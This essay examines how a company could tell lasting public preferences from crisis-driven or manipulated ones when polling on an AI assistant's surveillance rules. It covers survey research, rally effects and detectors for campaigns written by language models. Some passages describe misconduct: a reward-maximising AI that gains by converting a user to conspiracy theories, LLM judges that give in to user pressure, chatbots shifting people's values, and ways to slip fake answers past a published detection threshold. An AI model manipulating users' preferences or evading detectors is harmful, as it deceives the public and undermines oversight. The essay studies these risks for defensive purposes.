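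The choice of baseline can also decide the result. In Pew Research Center polls on giving up civil liberties, support was 26 points higher in September 2001 than in April 1997, but only six points higher than in April 1995, just after the Oklahoma City bombing. An analyst who assumes that the last available answer came from a calm period may be comparing two periods of public fear.

The same ambiguity appeared in the kidney study, which involved no crisis. Many participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. The choices alone can't show which, so Keswani and colleagues want researchers to ask people for their reasons as well.

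The company could show panellists their earlier and current answers and ask which one the assistant should follow, and why. It would then not have to assume that the calmer answer was wiser. But people would be making that judgement during the same crisis, and for some, neither answer may reflect a settled view.

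## The case against relying on detection

If neither of a panellist's answers reflects a settled view, a better detector won't reveal which one to follow. Sceptics about detection think this is common, because people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. They also expect manipulators to learn how any detector works and evade it. They recommend limiting how far and how fast any shift can change a decision, instead of trying to identify the cause of each shift.

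### Forming an answer on the spot

Much of the evidence comes from decades of survey research, which Ghafouri and colleagues apply to the training of AI systems. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several issues. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

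Some people have conflicting thoughts about a question. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people answer from whichever considerations come to mind, which would mean that no single answer is their real opinion. For example, someone might believe both that the state already knows too much about its citizens and that the police should be able to find bombers. After an attack, the second belief comes to mind more easily, so the person's answer on surveillance changes from "no" to "yes" although neither belief has changed.

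In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator had scored exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as errors such as careless reading, and only one as a real but unsettled preference. In a set of harm ratings, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version of much the same request.

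The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The effect on totals is better evidence, since dropping the least consistent annotators reversed the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Even so, Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model, and in the panels Kiley and Vaisey studied, most answers seem to vary around a lasting tendency. The sceptics' argument is strongest for questions that few people have considered, which probably include what an AI assistant should do about bulk surveillance.

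### Defending a choice they never made

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices on a page that was supposed to show only the answer they had picked. For four pairs, the page secretly showed the other answer. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but when shown the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, praised its accuracy.

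Psychologists call this choice blindness. The 91% figure makes people's choices look less meaningful than they were. In 69 of the 200 cases, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even though they didn't object to the swap. Their reasons fitted the substituted answer in only 42 cases and were too vague to classify in most of the others. People also seem to know their moral views better than their opinions of unfamiliar texts. In earlier experiments, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals of their moral and political attitudes. But Wu also cites research in which reversing people's recorded political answers shifted their voting intentions, so a false record of someone's views can change those views.

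Wu then tested whether a developer would notice unreliable labels. Wu randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a share of 160,800 comparisons, trained reward models on the result, and tested the models on unaltered comparisons. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% swapped, the labels carried no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points to the level of guessing.

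A developer could easily overlook a drop of 0.9 points. The drop at 30% is harder to dismiss, since the model had lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The gap between the scores a model gives the better and worse answers is a more sensitive measure. This gap halved at about 16% wrong labels in Wu's smaller model and about 33% in the larger one. Wu could reliably detect even 10% corruption, but needed several trained models and clean data for comparison. Developers rarely have both, so they are likely to miss corruption that is detectable in principle.

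Using language models as judges doesn't obviously solve the problem. Wu tested 15 models, all now superseded. Most objected when falsely told they had chosen the other answer, but when the user correctly recalled a model's choice and pressed it to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

### No neutral starting point

Even a stable, well-considered preference has causes outside the person. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Similarly, people who have lived under surveillance for years may stop objecting because objecting seems pointless. Their support would be steady, and a detector would find no sudden shift, fake accounts or inconsistent answers, yet many people would hesitate to call that support a free choice.

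Circumstances also shaped the baseline in the surveillance poll. The 40% who supported surveillance before the attack, and the 60% who didn't, had formed their views through years of news coverage, party loyalty and relative safety. A detector that measures departures from 40% therefore compares opinions formed under one set of circumstances with opinions formed under another.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this difficulty mathematically. In one example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it converts him, and he rates every later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in breaks even after two exposures and gains from the third onwards, so over a longer period its best strategy is to convert him. No policy is best by both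 sets of preferences, because Bob would never want to see the material before his conversion and would always want to see it afterwards.

Most readers will side with the original Bob. But if the story is about exercise that he hates at first and later enjoys, many will side with the later Bob, even though the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not reveal which preferences should count. They compared eight rules for choosing, five of which are shown in the table, and found problems with all of them.

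| Preferences that count | Reason to use them | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest | Later influence can't alter them | They can lock in old views, including mistaken ones |
| Those held at each moment | The person living through the moment judges it | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The latest | People often refine their views over time | Successful manipulation counts as success |
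| Those people would have had without the system | People can still change naturally | The system can't help people improve on that path |
| All of them | No earlier or later self ends up worse off | Often, only doing nothing qualifies |

In the surveillance poll, using people's earliest preferences gives 40% support and using their latest gives 58%. To find what people would have wanted without outside influence, the company would have to decide which influences to remove. Removing the attack, the news coverage or the officials' statements would each give a different figure. Carroll and colleagues assume complete knowledge of people's preferences and how they change, and the rules still conflict, so more accurate measurement would not settle which rule to use.

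This is a strong argument against trying to sort all preferences into genuine and false ones, but it doesn't affect every detector. Whether 300 answers came from one person with 300 accounts is a question of fact on any theory of preference. The argument also doesn't show that all outside causes are equally acceptable. An accurate report about the threat and a forged one can both raise support for surveillance, but only the forged one does so by deceiving people.

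### When manipulators know the rule

Detecting forged answers would still be difficult, because forgers can adapt. A company that lets the public decide has good reason to publish how it checks answers, since people whose answers it discards will want to know why. But publishing the method also shows forgers what to avoid.

Suppose true support for surveillance has reached 48%, and the company raises an alarm if a weekly figure is at least three standard errors, or about 4.7 points, above that baseline. A manipulator who knows the rule might slip 58 false "yes" answers into the week's 1,000. This would raise expected support to 51% and the chance of a majority from about 10% to about 75%, but the chance of an alarm would be only about 13%.

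Keeping the detection rule secret would help only for a while, because a persistent manipulator could submit small batches of answers and see which ones the company rejected. Secrecy would also prevent honest respondents from checking whether the company treated them fairly. Sceptics therefore prefer rules that limit influence directly, which can be public because knowing a limit doesn't by itself let a manipulator exceed it.

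### Medians, trimmed means and caps

One approach is to replace the ordinary average with a summary that extreme answers affect less, such as the median or a trimmed mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest.

Suppose the company asks 1,000 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the assistant should cooperate with surveillance. Honest answers are spread evenly between 30 and 50, and every false answer is 100.

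| Summary | No false answers | 50 false answers | 300 false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 43 | 58 |
| Mean without the top and bottom 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| Median | 40 | 40.5 | 44.3 |

The trimmed mean drops the 100 highest answers, so it works well until there are more than 100 false ones. The median is distorted less here, but only because the honest respondents roughly agree. If their answers were spread evenly between 0 and 80, then 300 false answers would push the median to about 57, almost as high as the mean. On a yes-or-no question, the median is the majority answer, so it would add no protection to the surveillance poll.

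A cap limits how much any one source can contribute. If 20 recruitment firms each supply 5% of the respondents, a manipulator who controls one firm and makes all its respondents answer "yes" can raise support only from 40% to 43%. Caps reduce the need for detection but do not remove it, because the manipulator could set up more firms and the company would still have to check who is behind each one.

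### Slowing the response

The company could also make its decision respond slowly to new figures. An exponential average gives the latest figure a fixed weight and leaves the rest to the previous average. With a weight of 0.1 a week, the calculation is

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × this week's figure

When support jumps from 40% to 58%, the average rises to only 41.8% in the first week. If support stays at 58%, the average after n weeks is 58 − 18 × 0.9ⁿ. It passes 50% in the eighth week and reaches about 51.7% after ten. If support returns to 40% after four weeks, the average peaks at about 46%, so the assistant's rule never changes. A manipulator using fake answers would have to supply 300 a week for eight weeks, or 2,400 in total, to produce a majority.

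The company could instead use a waiting period, acting on small changes at once but requiring a second poll, perhaps 12 weeks later, before making a large one. A panic that passes before the second poll would then not lead to a large change. But a manipulator who knew the date would need to fake answers only twice, 600 in total. To make this harder, the company could choose the date at random, or require a majority in every week of the waiting period.

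A delay can be longer in one direction than the other. The company could wait 12 weeks before allowing help with surveillance but withdraw permission as soon as the majority disappears. This protects against a mistaken "yes", which can't be undone, but makes a mistaken "no" more likely.

### Removing the incentive to lie

A person can manipulate feedback without fake accounts by exaggerating their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to prevent this. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

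One of their examples shows how an annotator can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and another only about caution. Answer A offers 0.5 units of each, while answer B offers 0.75 units of detail and no caution. If both annotators are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, the two views on caution cancel out, and B wins on detail by 0.75 to 0.5. The liar's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the honest annotator's falls from 0.5 to zero.

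Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one that removes every incentive to lie, can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The reason comes from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory. Such a method must always follow one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two options, and either can serve the group badly.

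They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each annotator values each quality, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each quality across annotators. It then chooses the behaviour that performs best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error. Adding a third annotator, who values detail and caution equally, shows why medians help. The honest values for caution are then 0, 1 and 1, with a median of 1. The median stays at 1 however strongly the first annotator pretends to dislike caution.

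Lying can still pay slightly, because the estimates are imperfect. With probability at least 1 − δ, an annotator's gain from misreporting is at most a constant times

κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, d is the number of qualities, and κ is larger when the comparisons are a poor guide to the behaviours the system could adopt. Each annotator would have to make about four times as many comparisons to halve this limit.

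The price is lower accuracy. Without constants and logarithms, the method can fall short of the best average benefit by up to

√(d/k) + κ* k √(d/n)

where κ* is a similar measure of coverage for the best behaviour alone. Extra annotators shrink the first term but enlarge the second, unless each of them also makes more comparisons. Doubling the number of annotators without letting the second term grow takes four times as many comparisons from each. Even if all the annotators want the same thing, the limit on the error is still k times larger than for a single annotator.

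These guarantees also assume that the system can vary each quality independently. That is doubtful for surveillance, where gathering more data usually means less privacy. The guarantees limit what one annotator can gain while everyone else's reports stay the same, so they don't cover someone who controls 300 accounts. The method also wouldn't filter out the effects of a crisis, because frightened people who support surveillance are reporting their preferences honestly.

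### What these rules still need to know

Slow rules delay justified changes as well as unjustified ones. If support rose steadily by half a point a week, the exponential average would settle 4.5 points behind it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* presents a mathematical model of a personal assistant that learns its user's values with the same kind of average, but also pulls the user towards its own outdated estimate. An assistant that learns slowly can therefore keep people attached to values that no longer suit their circumstances, and they may go on trusting it because it continues to agree with them. This prediction comes from a model rather than from observing real users, but it is a reason not to treat delay as neutral.

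Medians and caps also work only while manipulators are a minority. In the net-neutrality consultation, fake comments outnumbered the rest by about four to one, so the people who fabricated them would have mainly determined the median. If every answer in the surveillance poll comes from a different real person, none of these summaries can show whether the 58% are briefly frightened or have permanently changed their minds.

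Waiting can separate those two groups, but the company has to decide how long to wait. Suppose the 18-point rise is temporary. If it halves every four weeks, the exponential average peaks at about 45.5%, and the assistant's rule doesn't change. If it halves every 20 weeks, the average rises above 50% in week 11 and the assistant starts to help with surveillance. Actual support falls below 50% in about week 18, but the average stays above 50% until week 23, so the assistant keeps helping for about five weeks after surveillance has lost majority support.

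A weight of 0.05 would prevent this mistake, but if the rise were permanent, the company would change the rule in week 16 instead of week 8. To choose between the two weights, the company needs to estimate how quickly fear fades, and a detector based on decay requires the same estimate.

Choosing a method also requires a diagnosis. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting answers when preferences have legitimately changed, and using noise-tolerant training methods when people are merely inconsistent. A developer who can't tell these cases apart doesn't know which to use. The sceptics' rules are still useful because they limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis, but they can't entirely replace diagnosis.

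### Asking whether people endorse the change

If the origin of a preference can't settle whether it should count, the company can ask people whether they endorse it on reflection. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) calls for AI systems to distinguish changes that people would endorse after further thought from those produced by pressure or manipulation. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that asking about preferences helps shape them, so it proposes judging how they develop, including whether people endorse the changes, whether their views rest on facts and whether there are limits on manipulation.

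In the surveillance example, the company could tell respondents what investigators now know about the attack and who paid for any campaign it has uncovered. It could also present the main arguments on both sides and ask again a few weeks later.

The test is only partial. Edelman and colleagues point out that attempts to correct preferences depend on outside judgements, such as how much information is enough and which circumstances make a choice unreliable. Carroll's converted Bob would presumably endorse his own conversion. Wu's participants defended choices they had never made, so the company should be careful about telling people what their views are before asking them to reflect on those views.

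A failed test may be more informative than a passed one. If many supporters change their minds after learning that a report of a second planned attack was forged, the shift depended at least partly on the forgery, and the company can conclude this without defining a genuine preference. If they still support surveillance, they may have thought the matter through, or the campaign may have persuaded them so thoroughly that exposing it no longer changes their minds.

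## Do crisis preferences fade while considered ones last?

Decay tests and waiting periods both rely on the assumption that preferences caused by a crisis will fade and considered ones will last. But a crisis might permanently change what people want, and people who have thought carefully may change their minds again. Even if crisis preferences do fade, the company with the surveillance poll can only identify them by waiting if it knows whether fading takes weeks or years.

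Much of the evidence concerns the rally effect, a rise in support for political leaders during a crisis. This evidence is about trust and approval, so it may not apply to policy opinions or basic values.

### The rally effect

The political scientist John Mueller described the rally effect in 1970. By his criteria, an event has to be international, involve the national leader directly and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused" (quoted in Hegewald and Schraff, *Who rallies around the flag?*, 2022). The best-known rally followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 86% within days (Colloca, Roccato and Russo, *Rally ‘round the flag effects are not for all*, 2024).

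*‘Rally round the flag’* (2021), a study of Austria and France, cites research in which Bush's rally lasted more than a year, while rallies of 10 to 20 points lasted only weeks or months. Colloca and colleagues say that rallies after wars and terrorist attacks usually last two to eight months. A company that waited 12 weeks between polls might therefore take the second one after a small rally had ended or during a large one.

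Researchers disagree about why people rally, and the explanations have different implications for when a rally ends. Hegewald and Schraff summarise three older explanations. People may unite around national symbols, they may be angry and want retaliation, or the government may control most of the information, so that journalists report uncritically and opposition leaders keep quiet. If the last explanation is right, a rally should end when the opposition starts to criticise the government, even if the public is still afraid.

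Researchers dispute whether trust in governments rose during COVID-19 because people were afraid or because they approved of lockdowns. Bol and colleagues studied 15 Western European countries and concluded that people were rewarding their governments for lockdowns rather than reacting to the health crisis itself. If so, part of the apparent rally was a considered judgement about a policy. But trust also rose in countries that the virus had not yet reached, while Italy was already fighting it. People in those countries can't have been rewarding their own governments for lockdowns they had not imposed.

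### Trust in government during the pandemic

*‘Rally round the flag’* uses an Austrian panel survey with 13 waves of about 1,500 people each between late March and mid-July 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in the government was 0.7 in the first wave, up from just under 0.5 in January, and then fell steadily for three months. In France, trust was about 0.3 before the crisis and changed much less. By the summer, the gap between the two countries was about as wide as it had been in January.

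Every party in Austria's parliament backed the lockdown, while left-wing members of the French parliament voted against the emergency law or abstained. This fits the explanation based on opposition leaders. But the countries differed in other ways. France had more deaths and overloaded hospitals, and at the end of March about 60% of French respondents thought their government was doing too little.

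Austria's January figure came from a separate survey, and the panel's question mentioned the coronavirus crisis. Some of the initial rise may therefore reflect different respondents or different wording. The evidence for the later fall is stronger because the panel surveyed the same people again.

The researchers also compared changes in each person's trust with changes in how that person had seen the crisis one survey wave earlier. When Austrians came to see the virus as less of a threat to public health, their trust in the government dropped, as expected if fear had caused the rally. But trust also dropped when people began to think the restrictions were too extreme, whichever party they supported. These people may have been frightened in March and thoughtful in June. But a considered preference can also fade when the reasons for it have gone, and a lockdown is easier to justify when infections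 are rising than when they are falling, so they may have been thoughtful both times.

The rise lasted much longer in Germany. *From rally to reality* (Zoch and Wamsler, 2024) used 21,001 observations of 6,501 people from a national panel, with two waves before the pandemic and two during it. Respondents rated their trust in nine institutions, from the federal government to the press and social media, on a scale from 1 to 4. Compared with the same people's answers before the pandemic, average trust was 0.14 points higher in 2020/21, or about a third of a standard deviation, and 0.09 points lower in 2021/22.

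Because interviews were spread over several months, Zoch and Wamsler could also track trust month by month in the first of these waves. Trust was equally high from September 2020 to January 2021. It was slightly lower from February, but still above its pre-pandemic level about a year after the virus arrived. The Austrian study ended in the summer of 2020, too early to observe this.

German trust fell back to its baseline and then kept falling. If a company had taken its second poll just as trust crossed the baseline, it would have found no change and assumed that opinion was back to normal. The average also hid differences between institutions. In 2021/22, trust in the core political institutions was still above its pre-pandemic level, while trust in the police and social media was clearly below it. An analyst could therefore have dated the end of the rally differently depending on which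 institution the survey covered.

Zoch and Wamsler found that local infection rates had little influence and attributed the later decline largely to stricter government policies. The evidence for that explanation is weak. When they adjusted for restrictions, infections and personal circumstances, the estimated second-year decline shrank from 0.09 to 0.04 points, but its standard error grew from 0.01 to 0.05, so the restrictions could explain most of the decline or very little of it.

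In Italy, Colloca and colleagues surveyed people seven times between June 2019 and October 2022. Trust in parties, parliament and local administrations had risen by April 2020 but later fell below its pre-pandemic level, much as average trust did in Germany. Trust in the president, judiciary and police fell slightly from the start. Trust in the European Union and the United Nations fell early and later recovered. Italians seem to have judged the institutions they expected to manage the emergency differently from the rest.

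### Who returned first

In Austria, trust in the government fell among supporters of every party, but most among people who had voted for the opposition. At the height of the crisis, Austrians who saw the health threat as very severe had trusted the government whatever their party. As their fear declined, their trust again depended more on party loyalty.

The pattern was similar in New Zealand, where a national survey was under way when the government announced a lockdown on 23 March 2020. On a scale from 0 to 10, satisfaction with the government immediately rose by 0.7 points among voters for Labour, the main governing party, and by 1.7 points among voters for National, the main opposition party. National voters' satisfaction returned to its earlier level after about 60 days, while Labour voters' satisfaction was still above its earlier level after five months. Trust in politicians stayed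 higher in both groups throughout the five months.

However, the New Zealand survey classified people by the vote they intended to cast, or had cast, at the 2020 election. Someone who moved from National to Labour because of the lockdown would count as a Labour voter. The remaining National voters would be those least impressed by the government, which could make opposition supporters seem to return sooner than they did. The Austrian result is less exposed to this problem because that study used the vote people reported for a pre-pandemic election.

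Opposition supporters aren't always the first to withdraw their support for the government. In Sweden, support for the governing Social Democrats rose from 23% to 33% within a few weeks. Johansson, Hopmann and Shehata found that satisfaction with the government's handling of the pandemic then fell at a similar rate on the left, in the centre and on the right between April and August 2020.

Findings also differ on who joins a rally. Hegewald and Schraff followed 1,832 people in the Netherlands and found a strong rally among older people but none among the young. Supporters of populist parties and people on low incomes, who had started with less trust, rallied more than others. In Italy, by contrast, populist voters hardly rallied.

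The virus was far more dangerous to older people, and lockdowns disrupted young people's lives more, so both groups may have sensibly weighed the harms and benefits to themselves. The difference between them need not mean that older people panicked more. Similarly, if support for surveillance in the company's poll rose most among people living near the attack, the company could not conclude from this alone that their support was irrational or would soon disappear.

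### From trust to policies

Support for a policy can last longer than trust in the government that introduced it. *The Austrian Corona Panel Project* reports that between 66% and 73% of respondents thought the COVID-19 restrictions were adequate throughout the first months, while trust in the government was falling. That stability is partly misleading because the restrictions changed. Someone who approved of a strict lockdown in March and a much looser one in June may have changed their mind about lockdowns.

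Approval of each individual measure did fall steadily after its introduction. At the end of March, slightly more Austrians wanted stricter rules than looser ones, but this soon reversed, and by early June 28% found the restrictions too strong. Asking whether the government's measures were adequate was thus the least able to detect the change, although that question sounds the most relevant. The company would have the same problem if it revised its assistant's surveillance rule between polls and asked each time whether the rule was "about right".

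German respondents at first thought the benefits of the restrictions outweighed the economic costs, but this view began to weaken two weeks into the first lockdown.

Opinion on civil liberties in the United States took much longer to recover after September 2001. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of people who saw a need to give up some liberties was still above its 1997 level more than five years after the attacks. It then dipped and rose again. The polls measured what people thought was necessary, not quite what they wanted, and each used a new sample. New attacks and wars may also have renewed people's fears. Even so, a company that expected opinion to recover within the two to eight months that a rally usually lasts would have been wrong by years.

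British approval of restrictions did not rise until more than a week after the London bombings, so a waiting period of a few weeks would have ended with support higher than when it started.

### A shock with lasting effects

Reactions to a crisis can outlast it. Trust in national parliaments fell sharply throughout Europe during the Great Recession of 2008–2012, and research that Zoch and Wamsler cite found that the damage persisted after the recession ended. Zoch and Wamsler say that severe external threats tend to raise trust at first, while prolonged crises tend to erode it.

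A decay test would probably classify this fall in trust as a real change because it lasted. That may be correct, since people had several years to see how their governments handled the economy, and their distrust could be a considered response to that evidence. But the distrust could also come from continuing hardship rather than a judgement about parliament, and persistence alone doesn't show which.

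How to interpret a lasting shift therefore depends on how long the crisis lasts. A shift that lasts a year after a single bombing has outlived its immediate cause, while one that lasts a year during a pandemic may still be a direct reaction to it. The working definition of genuine value change applies only once the shock has passed, and it is hard to tell when that happens in a long crisis.

### Values after a ten-minute conversation

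Basic values are general goals, such as security, achievement or care for others, that guide choices in many situations. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) distinguish a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes slowly over years, from the values active during a particular decision. Active values are easier to change. A review of 25 experiments found small to medium changes in the values people reported, and the effects of one 30-minute exercise were still detectable four weeks later.

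Those experiments set out to change people's values, whereas Rahman and colleagues tested whether an ordinary conversation with a chatbot could change them unintentionally. They asked 200 adults in the United States to each write advice on three dilemmas. In one, a person had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner preferred to stay. After each dilemma, participants read 19 short descriptions of people with different values and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person resembled them.

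Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. Before writing about the second, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending an action or promoting any value. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, so that someone who gave high ratings to everything would not seem to have stronger values. They then calculated

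personal focus = (4O + 3E) / 7 − (C + T) / 2

Here O is openness to change (including independence and novelty), E is self-enhancement (including achievement and power), C is conservation (including security and tradition), and T is self-transcendence (including care for others). The weights 4 and 3 reflect the number of descriptions for each group of values. A person with a score above zero values personal goals more than social ones.

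Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points among people who had talked to ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). After the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The third part of the session took only about six minutes.

Part of the gap between the chatbot groups and the control group closed because the control group moved. Between the second and third measurements, personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups and rose by 0.11 in the control group. The chatbot groups' value profiles were still about 60% as far from their starting point as they had been just after the conversation. The chatbots can't account for all of that remaining change, because the control group's profile had also moved, without any conversation.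 An analyst who compared people only with their own earlier answers might have missed this and concluded that most of the effect had survived.

With 50 people per group, the study could have missed a small lasting effect. The third dilemma also changed the subject, which may have ended the shift sooner than time alone would have. By the end, people's value profiles in the ChatGPT and Gemini groups had become less spread out relative to the control group, mainly because people differed less in how sharply they ranked some values above others. The immediate questionnaire had not reliably detected this difference.

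Even a shift that lasts for minutes can affect a permanent decision. Participants wrote their advice on the second dilemma before the effect faded, using some of the words and ideas from their conversations. A rally can help a government pass emergency measures, which may stay in force after the rally ends. A poll on an AI assistant's rules could also record a brief shift if people discussed the question with a chatbot just before answering.

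### Persuasion that lasts

The chatbots in that experiment had no instructions to persuade anyone. Teng and colleagues instead tested a chatbot designed to change people's moral judgements. Five-minute conversations with it shifted those judgements for two weeks, while neutral conversations had no effect. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so their impressions would not have helped an investigator detect the manipulation.

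Rahman and colleagues cite other experiments in which messages written by language models had lasting effects on political opinions and longer conversations had lasting effects in reducing belief in conspiracy theories. Engineered changes can therefore outlast unplanned ones. The two-week effect was on verdicts about moral cases and the brief one was on value priorities, so the difference in duration may come from what the researchers measured as well as from the intent to persuade. Still, the results show that manipulation can produce lasting changes, so a change's persistence doesn't rule out manipulation.

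Some engineered changes may also meet the working definition. For example, if a chatbot uses accurate evidence to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, the person may still endorse the change after learning what the conversation was for.

### How much persistence reveals

The table compares the main results. The sizes are on different scales, so only the times are directly comparable.

| Shock or influence | What changed | Size | Time to return |
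|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of September 2001 | Approval of George W. Bush | +35 points | More than a year |
| Attacks of September 2001 | Belief that people must give up some liberties | +26 points on 1997 | Over five years, then a new rise |
| COVID-19, Austria | Trust in government | About +0.2 on a 0–1 scale | Most of the rise gone in about three months |
| COVID-19, New Zealand | Opposition voters' satisfaction with the government | +1.7 on a 0–10 scale | About 60 days |
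| COVID-19, New Zealand | Governing-party voters' satisfaction with the government | +0.7 on a 0–10 scale | Not back after five months |
| COVID-19, Germany | Average trust in nine institutions | +0.14 on a 1–4 scale | About a year or more, then below the baseline |
| Great Recession, Europe | Trust in national parliaments | Sharp fall | Persisted after the recession |
| Undirected chatbot conversation | Personal focus in values | +0.31 to +0.43 relative to control | No difference from control one task later |
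| Persuasive chatbot conversation | Moral judgements | Shift towards the chatbot's aim | Lasted two weeks |

Persistence is informative only if considered changes last more often than other changes do. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 80% of considered changes last for a year, that 40% of those made in fear do, and that the two kinds are equally common. Then 67% of the changes that last are considered (80 of every 120), compared with 25% of those that fade (20 of every 80). Waiting would improve the company's guess, but the company would still be wrong about a third of the time when it trusted a lasting shift. If a campaign's effects lasted as often as considered changes, waiting would not help to distinguish the two.

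The result also depends heavily on which past crisis the company uses as a guide. Suppose support for surveillance starts at 58% and falls evenly to 40% over 15 weeks, roughly as fast as trust fell in Austria. The exponential average with a weight of 0.1 would peak at about 47.6%, so the assistant's rule would not change. If support instead stayed at 58% for a year before returning to 40%, the average would stay above 50% from week 8 to week 57, and the assistant would help with surveillance for almost a year.

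For most of that year, the assistant would be doing what a majority wanted. Support might later fall because people had panicked and then calmed down, or because they had judged the danger correctly and then noticed that it had passed. To tell which, the company would have to ask people during the year why they supported surveillance, and check whether their reasons still applied.

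## Do detectors hold against campaigns written by language models?

An engineered shift in preferences can last as long as a considered one, so waiting won't necessarily expose it, and the company may have to detect the campaign directly. Coordination detectors look for sources that are too similar, such as accounts that post the same text at the same moment. A language model can word each account's posts differently, in several languages, at almost no cost.

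### The prediction

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) predict that malicious AI swarms will defeat older detectors. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt to people's responses, work across platforms and need little human supervision. Older detectors rely on copied text and synchronized posting, which swarms avoid by varying their wording and posting at uneven times.

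Such a swarm could fake agreement, and real people might then adjust their own opinions to what looks like the majority.

Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with the Russian campaign on Twitter during the 2016 US election, which relied on human labour. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Any greater effect from swarms is still a projection, and the article presents the harms it describes as conditional. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulation in which ten AI agents, told to promote a fictitious candidate, coordinated without human direction, but their audience was 40 other AI agents.

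Readers are unlikely to distinguish AI-written text from human writing. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people did so with 50–52% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and adds that automated detectors are unreliable on short texts.

### Proposed defences

Schroeder and colleagues don't expect any defence to be foolproof. They want to make manipulation more expensive and discovery more likely, and they acknowledge risks in most of their proposals.

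| Proposal | Purpose | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring for unusual coordination, with public audits | Finds suspicious groups without judging whether their claims are true | Swarms could learn to imitate real grassroots movements |
| Optional "AI shields" for users | Label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm | Swarms could file false reports against their opponents |
| Stronger proof that a person is behind an account | Makes each fake account more expensive | Many people lack identification, and dissidents need anonymity |
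| Openly labelled AI agents that answer a campaign | Spread accurate information quickly | Governments could use them to suppress dissent |
| Legal duties for platforms, backed by loss of advertising or app-store access | Platforms can profit from fake engagement, so they may not act voluntarily | Governments could enforce the rules selectively |

They also propose an independent network of researchers that would publish verified incident reports, and simulated platforms for testing detectors before new tactics appear.

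### Campaigns with known members

The prediction is hard to check on real platforms because researchers rarely know which accounts are coordinating. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by adding their own campaigns to real data from Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts.

They collected every message that 195 public channels published between March and August 2025, 1.07 million in total. About a fifth concerned the conflict involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. On the first day of the Iran–Israel war (13–24 June), the channels posted 10,201 messages about the conflict, about ten times the daily median for that summer.

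Each synthetic campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model wrote their posts in the voices of real channels. Ten posts a day were ordinary posts about the news, which served as cover. In most versions, another four a day pushed the campaign's fictional claim, such as a rumour that a humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers posted nothing to Telegram.

The researchers built 20 versions of the campaign. In some, the channels copied one text. In others, they paraphrased it, split it between English and Russian, or restated it in each channel's own voice, which the researchers call a persona campaign. The versions also differed in timing, links and size, and in whether they ran during the war or during two calm weeks in July. The researchers generated each version three times and averaged the results.

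Five detectors then gave every channel a suspicion score. A detector's AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen campaign channel higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

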